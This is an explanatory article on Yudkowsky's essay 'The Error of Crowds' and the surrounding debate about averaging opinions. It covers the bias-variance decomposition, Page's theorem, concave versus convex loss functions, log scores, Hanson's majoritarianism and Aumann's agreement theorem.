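# Yudkowsky's "The Error of Crowds": bias, variance and averaging opinions

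## What did Yudkowsky argue, and against whom?

"The Error of Crowds" is a short essay that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on artificial intelligence, published on 1 April 2007. It appeared on Overcoming Bias, a group blog about errors of human judgment to which the economist Robin Hanson also contributed. Some of the blog's readers wanted to use a statistical result, the bias-variance decomposition, as a reason to drop one's own opinion and adopt the average. When several people estimate a number and disagree at all, the squared error of their average estimate is smaller than the average of their squared errors. Yudkowsky accepted the mathematics but rejected the inference. The result is an algebraic identity that holds for any set of numbers, and it depends on squaring the errors. With a different measure of error, which he thought just as plausible, similar algebra favours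 the opposite advice.

Two days earlier, in "Statistical Bias", Yudkowsky had made a different point about averages, which is easily confused with this one. Averaging removes errors that vary from person to person but not errors that everyone shares, and this limits how accurate a crowd can be. The essay of 1 April is about whether the average's advantage over a typical member of the crowd gives that member a reason to defer.

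### The dispute of March 2007

Yudkowsky was arguing against a proposal by Hal Finney, a cryptographer who also wrote for the blog. In May 2006, Finney had already written to a mailing list about James Surowiecki's book *The Wisdom of Crowds*, in a message that BillK (2006) quoted in a reply titled *Wisdom of Crowds*. Finney wrote that individuals tend to be highly overconfident, yet the average of many guesses at the weight of a pig or the number of jelly beans in a jar usually comes within a few percent of the truth.

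Ten months later Finney made this a general rule. In *Philosophical Majoritarianism* (2007) he announced that on most issues he would treat the average opinion of humanity as "a better and less biased guide to the truth than my own judgment". The word "philosophical" distinguishes this doctrine from the political one that majorities should rule. The blogger Elanor, writing the same day, 20 March, in *Believing in the Majority* (2007), suspected that Finney meant it more as a thought experiment and remarked that he had practically asked readers to tear it apart.

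Finney started from overconfidence, which he considered one of the strongest and most universal biases. An overconfident person thinks his opinion is better justified than it is, so how sound it seems to him counts for little. Finney therefore wanted people to adopt the majority view by default and depart from it only for "good and convincing reasons". He did not claim that the majority is always right. He also knew that most people reject majoritarianism, which makes the doctrine look self-defeating. He answered that people defer to the majority in practice more than they admit, and that overconfidence could hardly have led him to a position that requires him to distrust himself.

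He also described a bell curve of human opinion on some question, with the truth somewhere to one side of the peak. People closer to the truth than the average would become less accurate by adopting the average, but they all lie on the truth's side of the peak, so they make up less than half of the total. Their exact share depends on how large the average's error is relative to the spread of opinion. If the average misses the truth by one standard deviation (the usual measure of a bell curve's width), about 48% of people are closer to the truth than the average. If it misses by a quarter of a standard deviation, only about 19% are. Finney concluded that majoritarianism works best where opinions range widely and the biases behind them largely cancel.

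Hanson replied with *Challenges of Majoritarianism* (2007), which mostly lists questions that a majoritarian would have to settle. These include whether to take the ordinary or geometric average of people's probabilities, whether to count babies or people who do not understand the question, and what to do if the average differs from the view of the obvious experts or changes with the wording. He ended with a point in Finney's favour. Although most people may well think they are better than average at judging the truth, he wrote, they should still grant that an average person does better to adopt the average view, because choosing his own belief adds error.

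Hanson was concerned with the amount of error, whereas Finney counted how many people do better than the average. Hanson's remark applies even if the crowd is badly wrong, because a typical member would still add an error of his own to the crowd's, and could remove it by adopting the average. The bias-variance decomposition expresses this idea as an equation.

### Bias, variance and the Emperor's height

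Comparing errors requires a loss function, a rule for scoring how bad an estimate is given the true value. The most common choice in statistics is squared error, the square of the distance between the estimate and the true value. Under this rule, a miss of 20 is four times as bad as a miss of 10.

In "Statistical Bias", Yudkowsky imagines a poll of Americans about the height of the Emperor of China, who is 200 cm tall. If every American believes he is 180 cm tall, every answer is off by 20 cm and the squared error is always 400. Now suppose that beliefs vary, with the same mean and a standard deviation of 10 cm. The pollster asks two people, who answer 190 cm and 170 cm.

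| | Estimate (cm) | Error (cm) | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First respondent | 190 | −10 | 100 |
| Second respondent | 170 | −30 | 900 |
| Average of the two errors | | −20 | 500 |
| Mean of the two estimates | 180 | −20 | 400 |

The variation has moved one answer 10 cm closer to the truth and the other 10 cm further from it. The average error is still −20 cm, but the average squared error has risen from 400 to 500, because the worse answer's squared error rises by more than the better answer's falls. Replacing both answers with their mean brings the average squared error back to 400.

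The difference of 100 is no accident of these numbers. Write *q* for the true value, *sᵢ* for the estimate of person *i*, and *c* for the mean of all the estimates. Each person's error then splits into two parts:

*sᵢ* − *q* = (*sᵢ* − *c*) + (*c* − *q*)

The first part is the person's distance from the mean. The second is the mean's distance from the truth, which is the same for everybody. Squaring both sides gives

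(*sᵢ* − *q*)² = (*sᵢ* − *c*)² + (*c* − *q*)² + 2(*sᵢ* − *c*)(*c* − *q*)

Now average this over all the people. In the last term (*c* − *q*) is a constant, and the distances (*sᵢ* − *c*) add up to zero, since that is what it means for *c* to be the mean. The term vanishes. For the respondent who answered 190 cm it comes to −400, and for the one who answered 170 cm to +400. What is left is the bias-variance decomposition:

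average of (*sᵢ* − *q*)² = (*c* − *q*)² + average of (*sᵢ* − *c*)²

The average squared error equals the squared bias plus the variance. The variance is the average squared distance of the individual estimates from their mean, here 100. The bias is the error of the mean itself, here −20 cm, and its square is 400. Statisticians usually write this identity for an estimator that can be run repeatedly, with expected values instead of averages. Yudkowsky did the same, and his estimator was asking a random American. The algebra is identical for a fixed group of people.

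The point about shared error also comes from "Statistical Bias". If the pollster goes on to ask a million people, the law of large numbers brings the mean of their answers very close to the population's mean belief, 180 cm. Averaging has removed the random error, but the squared error is still 400. Yudkowsky defined statistical bias as the error that one cannot correct by repeating the experiment many times and averaging the results. When the "experiment" is a crowd of people, this error can be called "shared bias", because it remains in the average when the members err in the same direction.

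In *Useful Statistical Biases* (2007), which he posted on the same day as "The Error of Crowds", Yudkowsky applied the distinction to a favourite piece of evidence for the wisdom of crowds. A classroom of students guesses the number of beans in a jar. The jar holds 850, the average guess is 871, and only one student comes closer. Yudkowsky was astonished that people should have almost no shared bias about beans, not that a crowd can beat an individual. Nearly every guess has to miss by more than the average does, yet the misses have to cancel almost exactly. He was somewhat suspicious of the story, and wondered whether experiments with less impressive averages had received less publicity.

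### From the identity to deference

A reader of "Statistical Bias" saw at once that the formula could be used to argue for majoritarianism. The crowd's squared error plus the crowd's variance equals the expected squared error of a random member, so a random member should do better by substituting the consensus for his own estimate. The same reader pointed to a new book, *The Difference*, in which the social scientist Scott Page called the formula the Diversity Prediction Theorem.

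Page's theorem is the decomposition with the variance moved to the other side. Page (2016), in *Diversity Bonuses*, a set of lecture slides, writes it as

(*c* − *q*)² = (1/*n*) Σ(*sᵢ* − *q*)² − (1/*n*) Σ(*sᵢ* − *c*)²

where *n* is the number of people and Σ means a sum over all of them. Below the formula stands a translation, "Crowd Error = Average Error - Diversity". Yudkowsky quoted a slightly longer version, in which collective error equals average individual error minus prediction diversity. For the Emperor's height that is 400 = 500 − 100.

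The new arrangement is mathematically equivalent, but calling the variance "diversity" makes it sound like a resource for the group rather than a defect of the estimates. Page uses the formula in arguing for cognitively diverse teams. Diversity in this sense is an average of squares, so it cannot be negative, and it is zero only when everyone gives the same estimate. The mean therefore has a lower squared error than the average member whenever people disagree.

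Yudkowsky explained how this seems to support deference before he attacked that argument. Suppose someone disagrees with a group she belongs to. The group's mean estimate is sure to beat its average member's. She can justify keeping her own estimate only if she knows that she did better than average, but studies show that nearly everyone believes that about themselves, so the belief is a poor guide. She should therefore be more modest and compromise a little. This reasoning would support both Finney's majoritarianism and what Yudkowsky called the modesty argument, the claim that people who know they disagree should move their estimates towards each other until they agree.

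The theorem concerns the average of the members' squared errors, so some members can still be more accurate than the mean. The American who answered 190 cm had a squared error of 100, and moving to 180 cm would have quadrupled it. Deferring to the mean lowers the expected squared error of a member picked at random, so the argument needs the further premise that each person should regard herself as such a member.

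### Yudkowsky's reply

His first objection was that the decomposition is a tautology. It applies to experts' estimates of where the NASDAQ stock index will close at the end of 2007, but he wrote that it would apply equally if their weights in pounds were treated as estimates of the dollar price of oil in 2020. Suppose three experts weigh 150, 170 and 220 pounds, and a barrel costs 40 dollars. The average squared error of the three weights is about 20,467. Their mean, 180, has a smaller squared error, 19,600, even though the experts' weights have nothing to do with the price of oil. The difference, about 867, is the variance of the weights, which Page calls prediction diversity.

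Yudkowsky's other examples were the luminosity of fireflies and the silicon content of pebbles. All of them show that the identity does not describe any process in the world. "Collective error" and "prediction diversity" are names for sums, and the identity holds whether or not people correct one another. So in his view the decomposition cannot be about modesty, overconfidence, sharing evidence or tolerating other opinions. He contrasted it with what he called the real modesty argument, a theorem by the game theorist Robert Aumann on when rational people can disagree. Aumann's theorem makes assumptions about how people arrive at their beliefs, so its conclusion can fail when they reason in some other way. The identity holds however people reason, so it provides no information about how they think.

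Yudkowsky's second objection, which he considered more important, was that the result depends on squaring the errors. He argued this with a story about a professor who has collected his students' written estimates of the value of a complicated expression on the blackboard. The professor tells them that the question has a hidden catch and that they all missed in the same direction, but he won't say whether they were too high or too low. He will deduct the *square root* of the size of each student's error from that student's grade, but they may revise their answers first. Yudkowsky asks whether the students would be wiser to talk the problem over or to refuse to listen to each other.

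The professor's rule is also a loss function, but it curves the opposite way from squared error. Squared error is convex, meaning that each further unit of error adds a larger penalty than the last. Under the square root, each further unit adds a smaller penalty, so the function is concave on either side of the truth. If all the students replaced their answers with the class average, those who had been closest would lose more marks than those who had been furthest away would gain. A student who cares only about her expected grade would therefore do better to hand in a randomly chosen classmate's estimate than the class average. This is as mathematically certain as Page's theorem, and both follow from Jensen's inequality, a general result about curved functions.

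The story depends on the professor's hint that everyone missed in the same direction. Without it, some estimates might be too high and others too low, so their mean might be close to the truth and the guarantee would no longer hold. Yudkowsky conceded this in a parenthesis and offered a real-world counterpart to the hint, the belief that shared bias accounts for more of the error than individual variance does. The essay uses the point from "Statistical Bias" here, as a condition of the example.

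Yudkowsky thought that the students would certainly be wise to talk, whatever the professor's rule, and he expected his readers to agree. But the example seems to recommend humming, and some readers have taken it as advice, which he did not intend. When the user badger (2011), in *[SEQ RERUN] The Error of Crowds* reposted the essay on LessWrong, a forum that grew out of the blog, the first commenter thought it implied that students should put their fingers in their ears. GreaterWrong's wiki entry *Error of Crowds* uses the title as a name for the effect itself, in which the average belief does worse than a random person's under some scoring rules.

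The argument depends on that agreement. Anyone who would still talk in the professor's class must have a reason to believe in conversation other than the convexity of squared error, since the professor does not use squared error. Such a person has to accept at least one of two conclusions.

One of Yudkowsky's points is that sharing thoughts and arguing over differences is not like averaging opinions. In the story, all the students missed on the same side, so the true answer lies outside the range of their estimates. An average always falls between the lowest and highest estimates, so it can't reach the true answer. The students could reach it by talking, if someone spotted the catch and explained it.

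The other possible conclusion is that a person who sticks to her opinion is not like a random member of the group. She may know something about how she reached her answer, for instance that she checked each step twice. The LessWrong wiki summary that badger posted with the essay omits this conclusion and keeps the one about conversation, although the original presents them as alternatives. Either would undermine the argument from Page's theorem to deference, which depends on treating conversation as averaging and a person who holds out as a random member of the group.

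Yudkowsky ended with a more general test. He wrote that when a line of reasoning gives knowledge a negative value, so that it "offers to pay to avoid true information", he usually considers this a reductio, a conclusion absurd enough to refute the reasoning. A student who equates conversation with averaging, and who knows how the professor marks, must expect listening to her classmates to lower her mark. She should therefore be willing to give up part of a mark for a pair of earplugs, even though she could listen and still hand in her original answer.

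## For which measures of error does averaging help?

Whether averaging lowers a group's error depends on the shape of the loss function. One way to score a group is to average its estimates and then work out the loss of that average. Another is to work out each member's loss and average the losses, which gives the expected loss of a member picked at random. Jensen's inequality puts the two results in order. If *f* is a convex loss function and *x₁*, …, *xₙ* are the members' errors, then

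*f*((*x₁* + … + *xₙ*)/*n*) ≤ (*f*(*x₁*) + … + *f*(*xₙ*))/*n*

so the average estimate does at least as well as a random member. For a concave function the sign turns round, and the average does no better than a random member.

Suppose two of the professor's students overestimate the answer by 4 and by 16, so their mean is 10 too high. If we plot the loss against the size of the error and draw a straight line between the points at 4 and 16, the height of the line at 10 is the average of the two students' losses, and the height of the curve there is the loss of their mean. The mean therefore has a smaller loss than the students' average if the curve is convex, because it then lies below the line, and a larger one if the curve is concave and lies above it.

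| Loss function | Loss at 4 | Loss at 16 | Average of the two losses | Loss of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 16 | 256 | 136 | 100 |
| Absolute error | 4 | 16 | 10 | 10 |
| Square root of error | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3.16 |

Absolute error is the distance from the truth. Its graph is a straight line on either side of the truth, so when all the estimates fall on one side, the mean's error equals the average error of a randomly chosen student. Finney wrote in a comment on the essay that people often judge errors informally by their absolute size, and that switching to the average then helps when the misses fall on both sides and does no harm when they all fall on one.

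*Are Ensembles Getting Better all the Time?* (2023) extends the inequality to growing groups. In machine learning, an ensemble is a set of models whose predictions are combined into one. If the loss is convex and the models are statistically interchangeable, the expected loss never rises as more models join. For other sufficiently smooth losses, larger ensembles eventually improve if the loss is convex around the value where the combined prediction settles, and eventually get worse if it is concave there. Larger groups can also do better or worse when a prediction counts only as right or wrong. The majority of three independent voters is right 64.8% of the time if each voter is right 60% of the time, but only 35.2% of the time if each is right 40% of the time.

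### Errors on both sides of the truth

Without the professor's hint that everyone missed in the same direction, errors may fall on both sides of the truth, and averaging can then either lower or raise the square-root loss. The graph of this loss is concave on each side of the truth but drops to a sharp point at zero, so a line joining the points for two errors of opposite sign can pass above or below the curve at their mean. With errors of −16 and +16, the mean is exactly right and has no loss, while a random student has a loss of 4. With errors of −1 and +15, the mean is off by 7 and has a loss of 2.65, while a random student's average loss is 2.44.

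For two estimates, the mean does worse under the square root when its error is more than four-fifths of its distance from either estimate. In the last example, the mean is off by 7 and lies 8 from each student's estimate, so it does worse.

If opinions follow a bell curve, Yudkowsky's real-world version of the hint, that shared bias outweighs individual variance, is nearly the right condition for averaging to increase the expected loss. By numerical calculation, the increase begins at a shared bias of about 1.03 standard deviations. On a bell curve, averaging under the professor's rule can reduce the expected loss considerably when the bias is small and increases it only slightly when the bias is large. With a standard deviation of 1 and a shared bias of 0.5, a large crowd's mean has a loss of 0.71 and a random member has an expected loss of 0.87. With a shared bias of 2, the mean's loss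 is 1.41 and the random member's is 1.37.

Picking a random classmate may not be the best policy either if the only aim is to minimise the professor's penalty. In a comment on badger's repost, Pavitra suggested choosing at random between the highest and lowest answers. For errors of 4, 10 and 16, the average penalty is 3.16 for the mean, 3.05 for a random member and 3.00 for a fair coin flip between the extremes. But for errors of 4, 5 and 16, the fair coin's penalty is 3.00, higher than a random member's (2.75) or the mean's (2.89). Weighting the coin so that its expected answer equals the class mean lowers its penalty to 2.72. When all the errors are on one side, this weighted coin never does worse on average than a random member, because under a concave loss a gamble between two extremes has an average penalty no higher than that of a sure estimate equal to its expected answer. This makes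 Yudkowsky's example look even stranger, since the best policy would be to submit either the highest or the lowest answer and never one in between.

### A random member and most members

Even under squared error, the mean can do worse than most members of the group. The guarantee is only that its squared error is no larger than the members' average squared error. Suppose nine of ten people estimate a quantity exactly and the tenth is off by 100. The mean is off by 10, so it is worse than nine of the ten estimates. The identity still holds, because the average squared error (1,000) equals the variance (900) plus the mean's squared error (100). A random member's expected loss is high only because of the one-in-ten chance of picking the person who was off by 100.

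*When is a crowd wise?* (2014) calls a crowd wise if its combined prediction has a lower expected loss than that of an individual picked at random. Anyone who reads the decomposition as "the crowd beats most people" is using a different benchmark, and in real data a crowd can meet the first benchmark but not the second. *The wisdom of statistically manipulated crowds*, a blog post, quotes a 2011 experiment by Lorenz and colleagues in which the arithmetic mean was closer to the truth than individual estimates in only 21.3% of cases. The post also quotes the physicist Chad Orzel, who thought this unsurprising given the distribution of the guesses and noted that the researchers preferred the geometric mean for that reason. In every one of those cases, the arithmetic mean still had a lower squared error than the guesses had on average, because the decomposition guarantees it.

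The identity also does not guarantee that a more diverse crowd will be more accurate. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, points out that prediction diversity and average individual error depend on the same estimates, so changing one generally changes the other. In his example, where the true value is 0.5, diversity rises from 0.04 to 0.14, but the crowd's squared error also rises, from about 0.0025 to about 0.1056, because the new estimates are much worse on average. He criticises a lecture in which Page attributed the madness of crowds to like-minded people who are all wrong. A very diverse crowd can also be badly wrong if its average individual error is much larger than its diversity. Romaniega adds that Page makes the point correctly elsewhere.

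### Why the straight average?

*Aggregating for accuracy*, a post on the philosophy blog M-Phi, proves that taking the ordinary mean is the only way of combining estimates that never gives a larger squared error than picking a member at random would give on average.

The proof is short. Let *v* be the combined estimate, *c* the mean and *q* the truth. Subtract the average squared error of the members from the squared error of *v*. The terms in *q*² cancel, and what remains is

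2(*c* − *v*)*q* + *v*² − average of *sᵢ*²

This is a linear function of the truth. If *v* differs from the mean, the line has a slope, so it is above zero for some value of *q*, where the combined estimate does worse than a random pick. For example, someone might combine the two Americans' estimates of the Emperor's height, 190 and 170 cm, into an estimate of 185. If the Emperor were 170 cm tall, the squared error of 185 would be 225, while a random respondent's would average 200.

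The argument assumes that the truth can take any value, but a probability forecast is scored against either 1 (the event happens) or 0 (it doesn't). With forecasts of 0.9 and 0.5, the mean is 0.7, but any value from 0.64 to 0.72 has a lower squared error than a randomly picked forecaster has on average, whether or not the event happens. The result also assumes that every member is equally likely to be picked. If some are more likely to be picked than others, the only safe rule is the average weighted by those chances. A rule that never does worse than a random pick also isn't necessarily the most accurate one, since someone who knows which estimates are good may do much better by ignoring the rest.

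### The log score

In the comments, Hanson suggested averaging people's probability distributions instead of their point estimates. Yudkowsky replied that the natural loss function for probabilities is the log score, and that Jensen's inequality applies to it but the bias-variance decomposition does not. The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. A forecast of 0.9 has a loss of 0.105 if the event happens and 2.303 if it doesn't.

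An exact decomposition for this score did exist. Heskes published it in 1998, for losses based on the logarithm of a probability, and refers back to it in *Bias-variance decompositions* (2025). It replaces the arithmetic mean with a geometric one. For a yes-or-no event, this means turning each probability into odds (the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't) and taking their geometric mean. Forecasts of 0.9 and 0.5 correspond to odds of 9 and 1, whose geometric mean is √(9 × 1) = 3, which is a probability of 0.75.

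| | Loss if the event happens | Loss if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast of 0.9 | 0.105 | 2.303 |
| Forecast of 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Average of the two losses | 0.399 | 1.498 |
| Arithmetic mean, 0.70 | 0.357 | 1.204 |
| Geometric mean of odds, 0.75 | 0.288 | 1.386 |

Both ways of pooling beat a forecaster picked at random, whether or not the event happens. The arithmetic mean reduces the error by 0.043 if it happens and by 0.294 if it doesn't, so nobody can calculate the reduction before knowing the outcome. The geometric mean of odds reduces the error by 0.112 either way.

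The geometric mean of the two probabilities for the event is √(0.9 × 0.5) = 0.671, and the geometric mean of the probabilities against it is √(0.1 × 0.5) = 0.224. The logarithm of a geometric mean is the average of the logarithms, so the loss from these pooled numbers equals the average loss. But they add up to 0.894, and probabilities must add up to 1. Dividing both by 0.894 gives 0.75 and 0.25, and lowers the loss by −ln 0.894 = 0.112 whether or not the event happens. This reduction plays the role of the variance. It depends only on the forecasts and is zero only if they agree.

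Yudkowsky's comment is therefore correct about the formula in his essay, which uses squared distances from an arithmetic mean. It is too strong if it means that the log score has no counterpart to this formula. But the counterpart doesn't make geometric pooling better than arithmetic pooling. In this example, the arithmetic mean has the lower loss if the event doesn't happen.

### Which losses have a decomposition?

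Heskes's 2025 paper shows how far such identities extend. He calls a decomposition "clean" if the expected loss is exactly the sum of a bias term and a variance term, and the variance doesn't depend on the truth. (If the truth is random, a further term accounts for that noise.) Absolute error has no clean decomposition, as the two students' estimates show. When both are too high, by 4 and 16, averaging doesn't reduce the expected error. If the true answer lay halfway between the same two estimates, each would be off by 6 and averaging would reduce the expected error by 6. The estimates have the same spread in both cases, so no measure of diversity computed from them alone can equal the reduction. Under squared error, the reduction is 36 in both cases.

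The losses that pass belong to a family called Bregman divergences, or become members of it after a change of scale. To construct one, draw any smooth, strictly convex curve *A* and the straight line that touches it at the estimate *y*. The loss is the gap between the curve and the line at the true value *t*:

*A*(*t*) − *A*(*y*) − *A*′(*y*)(*t* − *y*)

where *A*′ is the slope of the curve. If *A*(*y*) = *y*², the gap is exactly (*t* − *y*)², the squared error. Another choice of curve leads to the log score. Pfau (2025), in *A Generalized Bias-Variance Decomposition for Bregman Divergences*, gives a short proof of the decomposition for the whole family, and notes that it covers the cross-entropy loss common in training language models.

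Heskes proved the converse, that no other continuous loss has a clean decomposition if it is never negative and is zero only when the estimate is exactly right. Of the losses that do have one, the only symmetric ones, which treat estimate and truth alike, are squared distances on some scale. This excludes absolute error and the professor's square root. Page's equation therefore has no reversed version under the square root, although the inequality does reverse. Averaging can still be safe without an exact identity. Under absolute error, for example, the mean's error is never larger than the members' average error.

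Every loss with a clean decomposition has its own kind of average, which may not be the arithmetic mean. Suppose that the truth is 100, two people guess 100 and 10,000, and the loss is the square of the error measured in factors of ten. The losses are 0 and 4, for an average of 2. The arithmetic mean of the guesses, 5,050, has a loss of 2.90, so ordinary averaging does harm. Their geometric mean, 1,000, has a loss of only 1. Someone must therefore decide how to measure error before mathematics can settle Hanson's question in *Challenges of Majoritarianism* about which average a majoritarian should take.

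### Are convex losses the normal case?

Some readers accept Yudkowsky's algebra but consider the square root too unusual to matter. In the comments on *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*, abramdemski (2018) objected that the essay relies on a nonconvex error function. He argued that error functions will mostly be convex in practice, citing a paper by the philosopher Benjamin Levinstein.

*A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* (Levinstein 2017) supports a slightly different claim. Levinstein asks how a practical person should value the accuracy of her probabilities. Someone who gives rain a 30% chance does not yet know whether she will use that number to decide about an umbrella, a car journey or a bet, but she can average the losses from the decisions she might face. Using a theorem by M. J. Schervish, Levinstein argues that this average is a strictly proper scoring rule, which means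 she expects her own probability to score better than any other.

The professor's square root is not proper when applied to probabilities. A forecaster who believes an event has a 0.9 chance would expect to lose about 0.38 by reporting 0.9 and only 0.10 by claiming certainty. So Levinstein's argument gives a reason not to score beliefs that way. But it also excludes absolute error, which is convex, and allows some scores that are not convex.

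Under the spherical score, one of the proper scores that Levinstein lists, taking the arithmetic mean of forecasts can increase the loss. If an event happens, the loss for a forecast *x* is 1 − *x*/√(*x*² + (1 − *x*)²). Forecasts of 0.05 and 0.3 then lose 0.777 on average, while their arithmetic mean, 0.175, loses 0.793. The same mathematics as for the log score gives a suitable average for the spherical score. For these two forecasts it is about 0.195, and its loss is about 0.013 lower than their average loss whether or not the event happens. A better version of the objection would be that sensible scores for probabilities come with some form of pooling that beats a forecaster picked at random.

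According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms*, James Joyce in 1998 required every legitimate measure of inaccuracy to be strictly convex, though strict propriety is now the more common assumption. Neither condition covers the professor's class, whose members are estimating a number. For such estimates, nonconvex losses are not especially unusual, since any penalty with a ceiling is nonconvex. If the professor deducted the squared error but never more than 100 marks, the students who missed by 4 and 16 would lose 58 on average, while a student who guessed their mean would lose 100. Heskes notes that convex losses are sensitive to outliers, and that losses designed to be less sensitive fall outside his theorem.

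The objection weakens Yudkowsky's claim that other error functions are "just as plausible" as the square, at least where people are stating probabilities. It weakens the rest of the essay much less, because the professor's rule only has to be possible for the story to work. In response to disagreement, abramdemski concluded, averaging is better than doing nothing but worse than a Bayesian update, which treats other people's opinions as evidence.

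## Does the argument defeat deference to the majority?

Hanson objected in the comments that Yudkowsky had refuted a claim majoritarians need not accept. He wrote that majoritarians should use "some average appropriate to the problem", rather than submit the mean of everyone's guesses whatever the penalty, and that Yudkowsky had not worked out the best answer in the professor's classroom.

Yudkowsky replied that people cite the decomposition to support majoritarianism because they take majoritarianism to recommend the group's mean. If it does, a randomly chosen student's estimate beats the mean under the professor's rule. If it recommends something else, the decomposition supports a rival policy. And if majoritarians endorse whatever answer others later find to be best, nobody can use the doctrine to decide what to do in advance. He also asked what had happened to the idea that the average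 opinion was likely to be true, and not just useful.

Hanson then gave a definite rule. A majoritarian averages everyone's most recent probability distributions, which assign a probability to every possible answer, and makes the choice with the highest expected utility under that average. Hanson thought the classroom case was unfair by this standard, because Yudkowsky complains that the average does badly when the professor collected the estimates before revealing new information and announcing a new penalty.

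For example, suppose three students wrote 90, 100 and 110, and after the professor's hint they all think the answer is equally likely to be 80 or 120. The class mean, 100, has an expected penalty of √20, or 4.47 marks. A randomly chosen estimate does slightly better, at 4.37. A student who follows Hanson's rule would submit 80 or 120. She would be equally likely to lose nothing or √40 marks, so her expected penalty is only 3.16. Hanson's rule therefore does better here than the random pick that Yudkowsky offered as the superior alternative.

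Hanson also pointed out that the mean of point estimates depends on the scale people use. If one person thinks the sides of a cube are 1 metre long and another thinks they are 3 metres long, the mean is 2 metres, which gives a volume of 8 cubic metres. If they estimate the volume instead, they answer 1 and 27 cubic metres, and the mean is 14. Averaging their probability distributions avoids the problem, because the result is an even chance of the small cube or the large one whether they estimate length or volume.

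Yudkowsky called this a fair reply for saving majoritarianism, but not for saving the argument based on the decomposition, which needs point estimates and squared error. He seems right on both points. The log score has a similar identity, but it too compares the pool only with a forecaster picked at random, so someone who wants to keep her own forecast can still deny that she resembles one. Yudkowsky ended the exchange by writing that what mattered was whether "you legitimately believe yourself to be above-average", or whether keeping your own opinion is like being a randomly selected member of the group.

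The essay also doesn't refute Finney's original argument. He counted how many people on a bell curve of opinion are closer to the truth than the average is, and that count is the same whether the penalty for an error is its square or its square root. His argument can fail if opinions don't follow such a curve, or if a person has good reason to think her own opinion is near the truth.

### Aumann's theorem and two coins

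Aumann's agreement theorem, which Yudkowsky called the real modesty argument, gives people a reason to doubt themselves that doesn't depend on any loss function. Suppose two people start with the same prior, meaning the same probabilities before either has learned anything. They then update on different information using Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given new evidence. Aumann proved in 1976 that if their new probabilities for some event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge is a demanding condition because it requires that both people know the two numbers, that both know the other knows them, and so on without end.

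To prove this, suppose it is common knowledge that Ann's probability for the event is *p* and Bob's is *q*. Then there is a set of possible situations, which both of them know to include the real one, where Ann's information would always lead her to *p* and Bob's would always lead him to *q*. Averaging over everything Ann might have learned within this set gives *p* as the probability of the event given the set alone. The same calculation for Bob gives *q*. They share a prior, so this probability has only one value, and *p* equals *q*.

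Real people have different priors and make mistakes. Hanson and the economist Tyler Cowen extended the theorem to weaker assumptions, under which if two people with the same prior persistently disagree, at least one of them must still be making a mistake. The theorem doesn't identify which one, or imply that they should compromise. Ideal Bayesians agree because each is looking for the truth, and Yudkowsky doubted that people could fix their disagreements by imitating that agreement without the reasoning behind it.

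Finney gave a clear example of the difference in a comment on Yudkowsky's earlier post about the modesty argument. Someone flips two fair coins, and both land heads. One person sees only the first coin and another sees only the second, so each gives a probability of 1/2 that both are heads. When they hear each other's probabilities, both should move to 1, because anyone who had seen tails would have said 0. Averaging would have left them at 1/2.

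In that version the two people never disagree, so Finney added one in which they do. The first coin now has a 60% chance of landing heads, and both people know this. The person who has seen it land heads still says 50%, because the other coin is fair, while the person who has seen the fair coin says 60%. Their average is 55%, but both should again move to 100%, which takes the person who started at 60% away from the other's estimate. They end up agreeing, as Aumann's theorem requires, on a number far above both of their first estimates.

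Yudkowsky responded by restricting the modesty argument to people who have common knowledge that they disagree, which the two observers lack when they first report. As he understood the argument, it applies after two people have explained their reasons and still disagree. Each should then treat the other's failure to be persuaded as further evidence. The coin example doesn't refute that, but it does show that learning from someone differs from averaging your opinion with hers. Hanson's rule gives the right answer here only because it uses the *most recent* distributions, and by then the observers have already reached that answer by exchanging evidence.

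### Can people tell that they are better than average?

Yudkowsky treated what people say as evidence, and used a causal model of how their minds work to decide what it was evidence of. One of his examples was a customer of the phone company Verizon, whose support staff insisted that 0.002 cents was the same as 0.002 dollars. A count of opinions would favour the staff, but their agreement was weak evidence about arithmetic. As a commenter noted, they were all relying on the same computer display, and conceding the point would have meant admitting a corporate mistake that affected numerous bills.

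Hanson granted that such cases might exist, but asked how people can know they are in one. Feeling obviously right is a poor indicator, and in most disputes with Verizon the customer is probably wrong. He argued that until people find a reason to think they make this mistake less than others, they should dismiss opponents less often than they are inclined to.

Gregory Lewis, a researcher on catastrophic biological risks, developed the case for deference in "In Defence of Epistemic Modesty" (2017). He held that a person should give their own conviction no more weight than that of any one "epistemic peer", someone equally well placed to judge. Suppose Adam gives a probability of 0.8 that a tree is an oak and Beatrice gives 0.4, after each has heard all the other's arguments. An outsider who knows only that they are peers would settle on 0.6. Lewis thought that Adam and Beatrice should do the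 same, since the right answer cannot depend on which of them a person is. If Adam gives his own reasoning extra weight, he counts it twice, because his 0.8 already includes it.

This argument relies on symmetry between the two people, not on squared error, so "The Error of Crowds" doesn't refute it. Lewis cites Finney's coins in a footnote and concedes that straight averaging is not quite the right rule. His appeal to the wisdom of crowds is more open to criticism. He writes that the average of 100 guesses has a tenth of the expected error of a single guess, but his model assumes that the guesses centre on the true value, so it leaves out shared bias.

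The blog post *Epistemic modesty* (2017) discusses a difficulty with symmetry. If disagreement from one equally competent person can lower someone's confidence in a belief from 80% to 50%, the opinions of billions should overwhelm her own, and she could never rationally defy a consensus. Allowing for one's own fallibility also leads to a regress. Any method of reasoning may be flawed, so a cautious person lowers her confidence. But her corrected method may be flawed too, and if she keeps correcting it, she ends up believing very little.

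Lewis is most persuasive about people who consider themselves exceptions. He argues that a critic who shows that the experts are biased still has to show that she is better overall, because she may have the same bias and know less. Lewis thought that even people with a reputation for being right against the consensus were wrong more often than not, though they were right more often than chance would predict.

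Yudkowsky answered the general case for modesty in "Against Modest Epistemology", a chapter of his book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017). He argued that a good Bayesian uses all the available evidence, including evidence about her own reasoning. Someone who has studied the research on bias and practised correcting for it knows more about herself than "I use methods that I think are good". He thought modesty would require her to ignore these details because a crackpot could make a similar claim. The same rule, he thought, would also require her to assign a probability of about a third to being asleep, since many dreamers believe they are awake.

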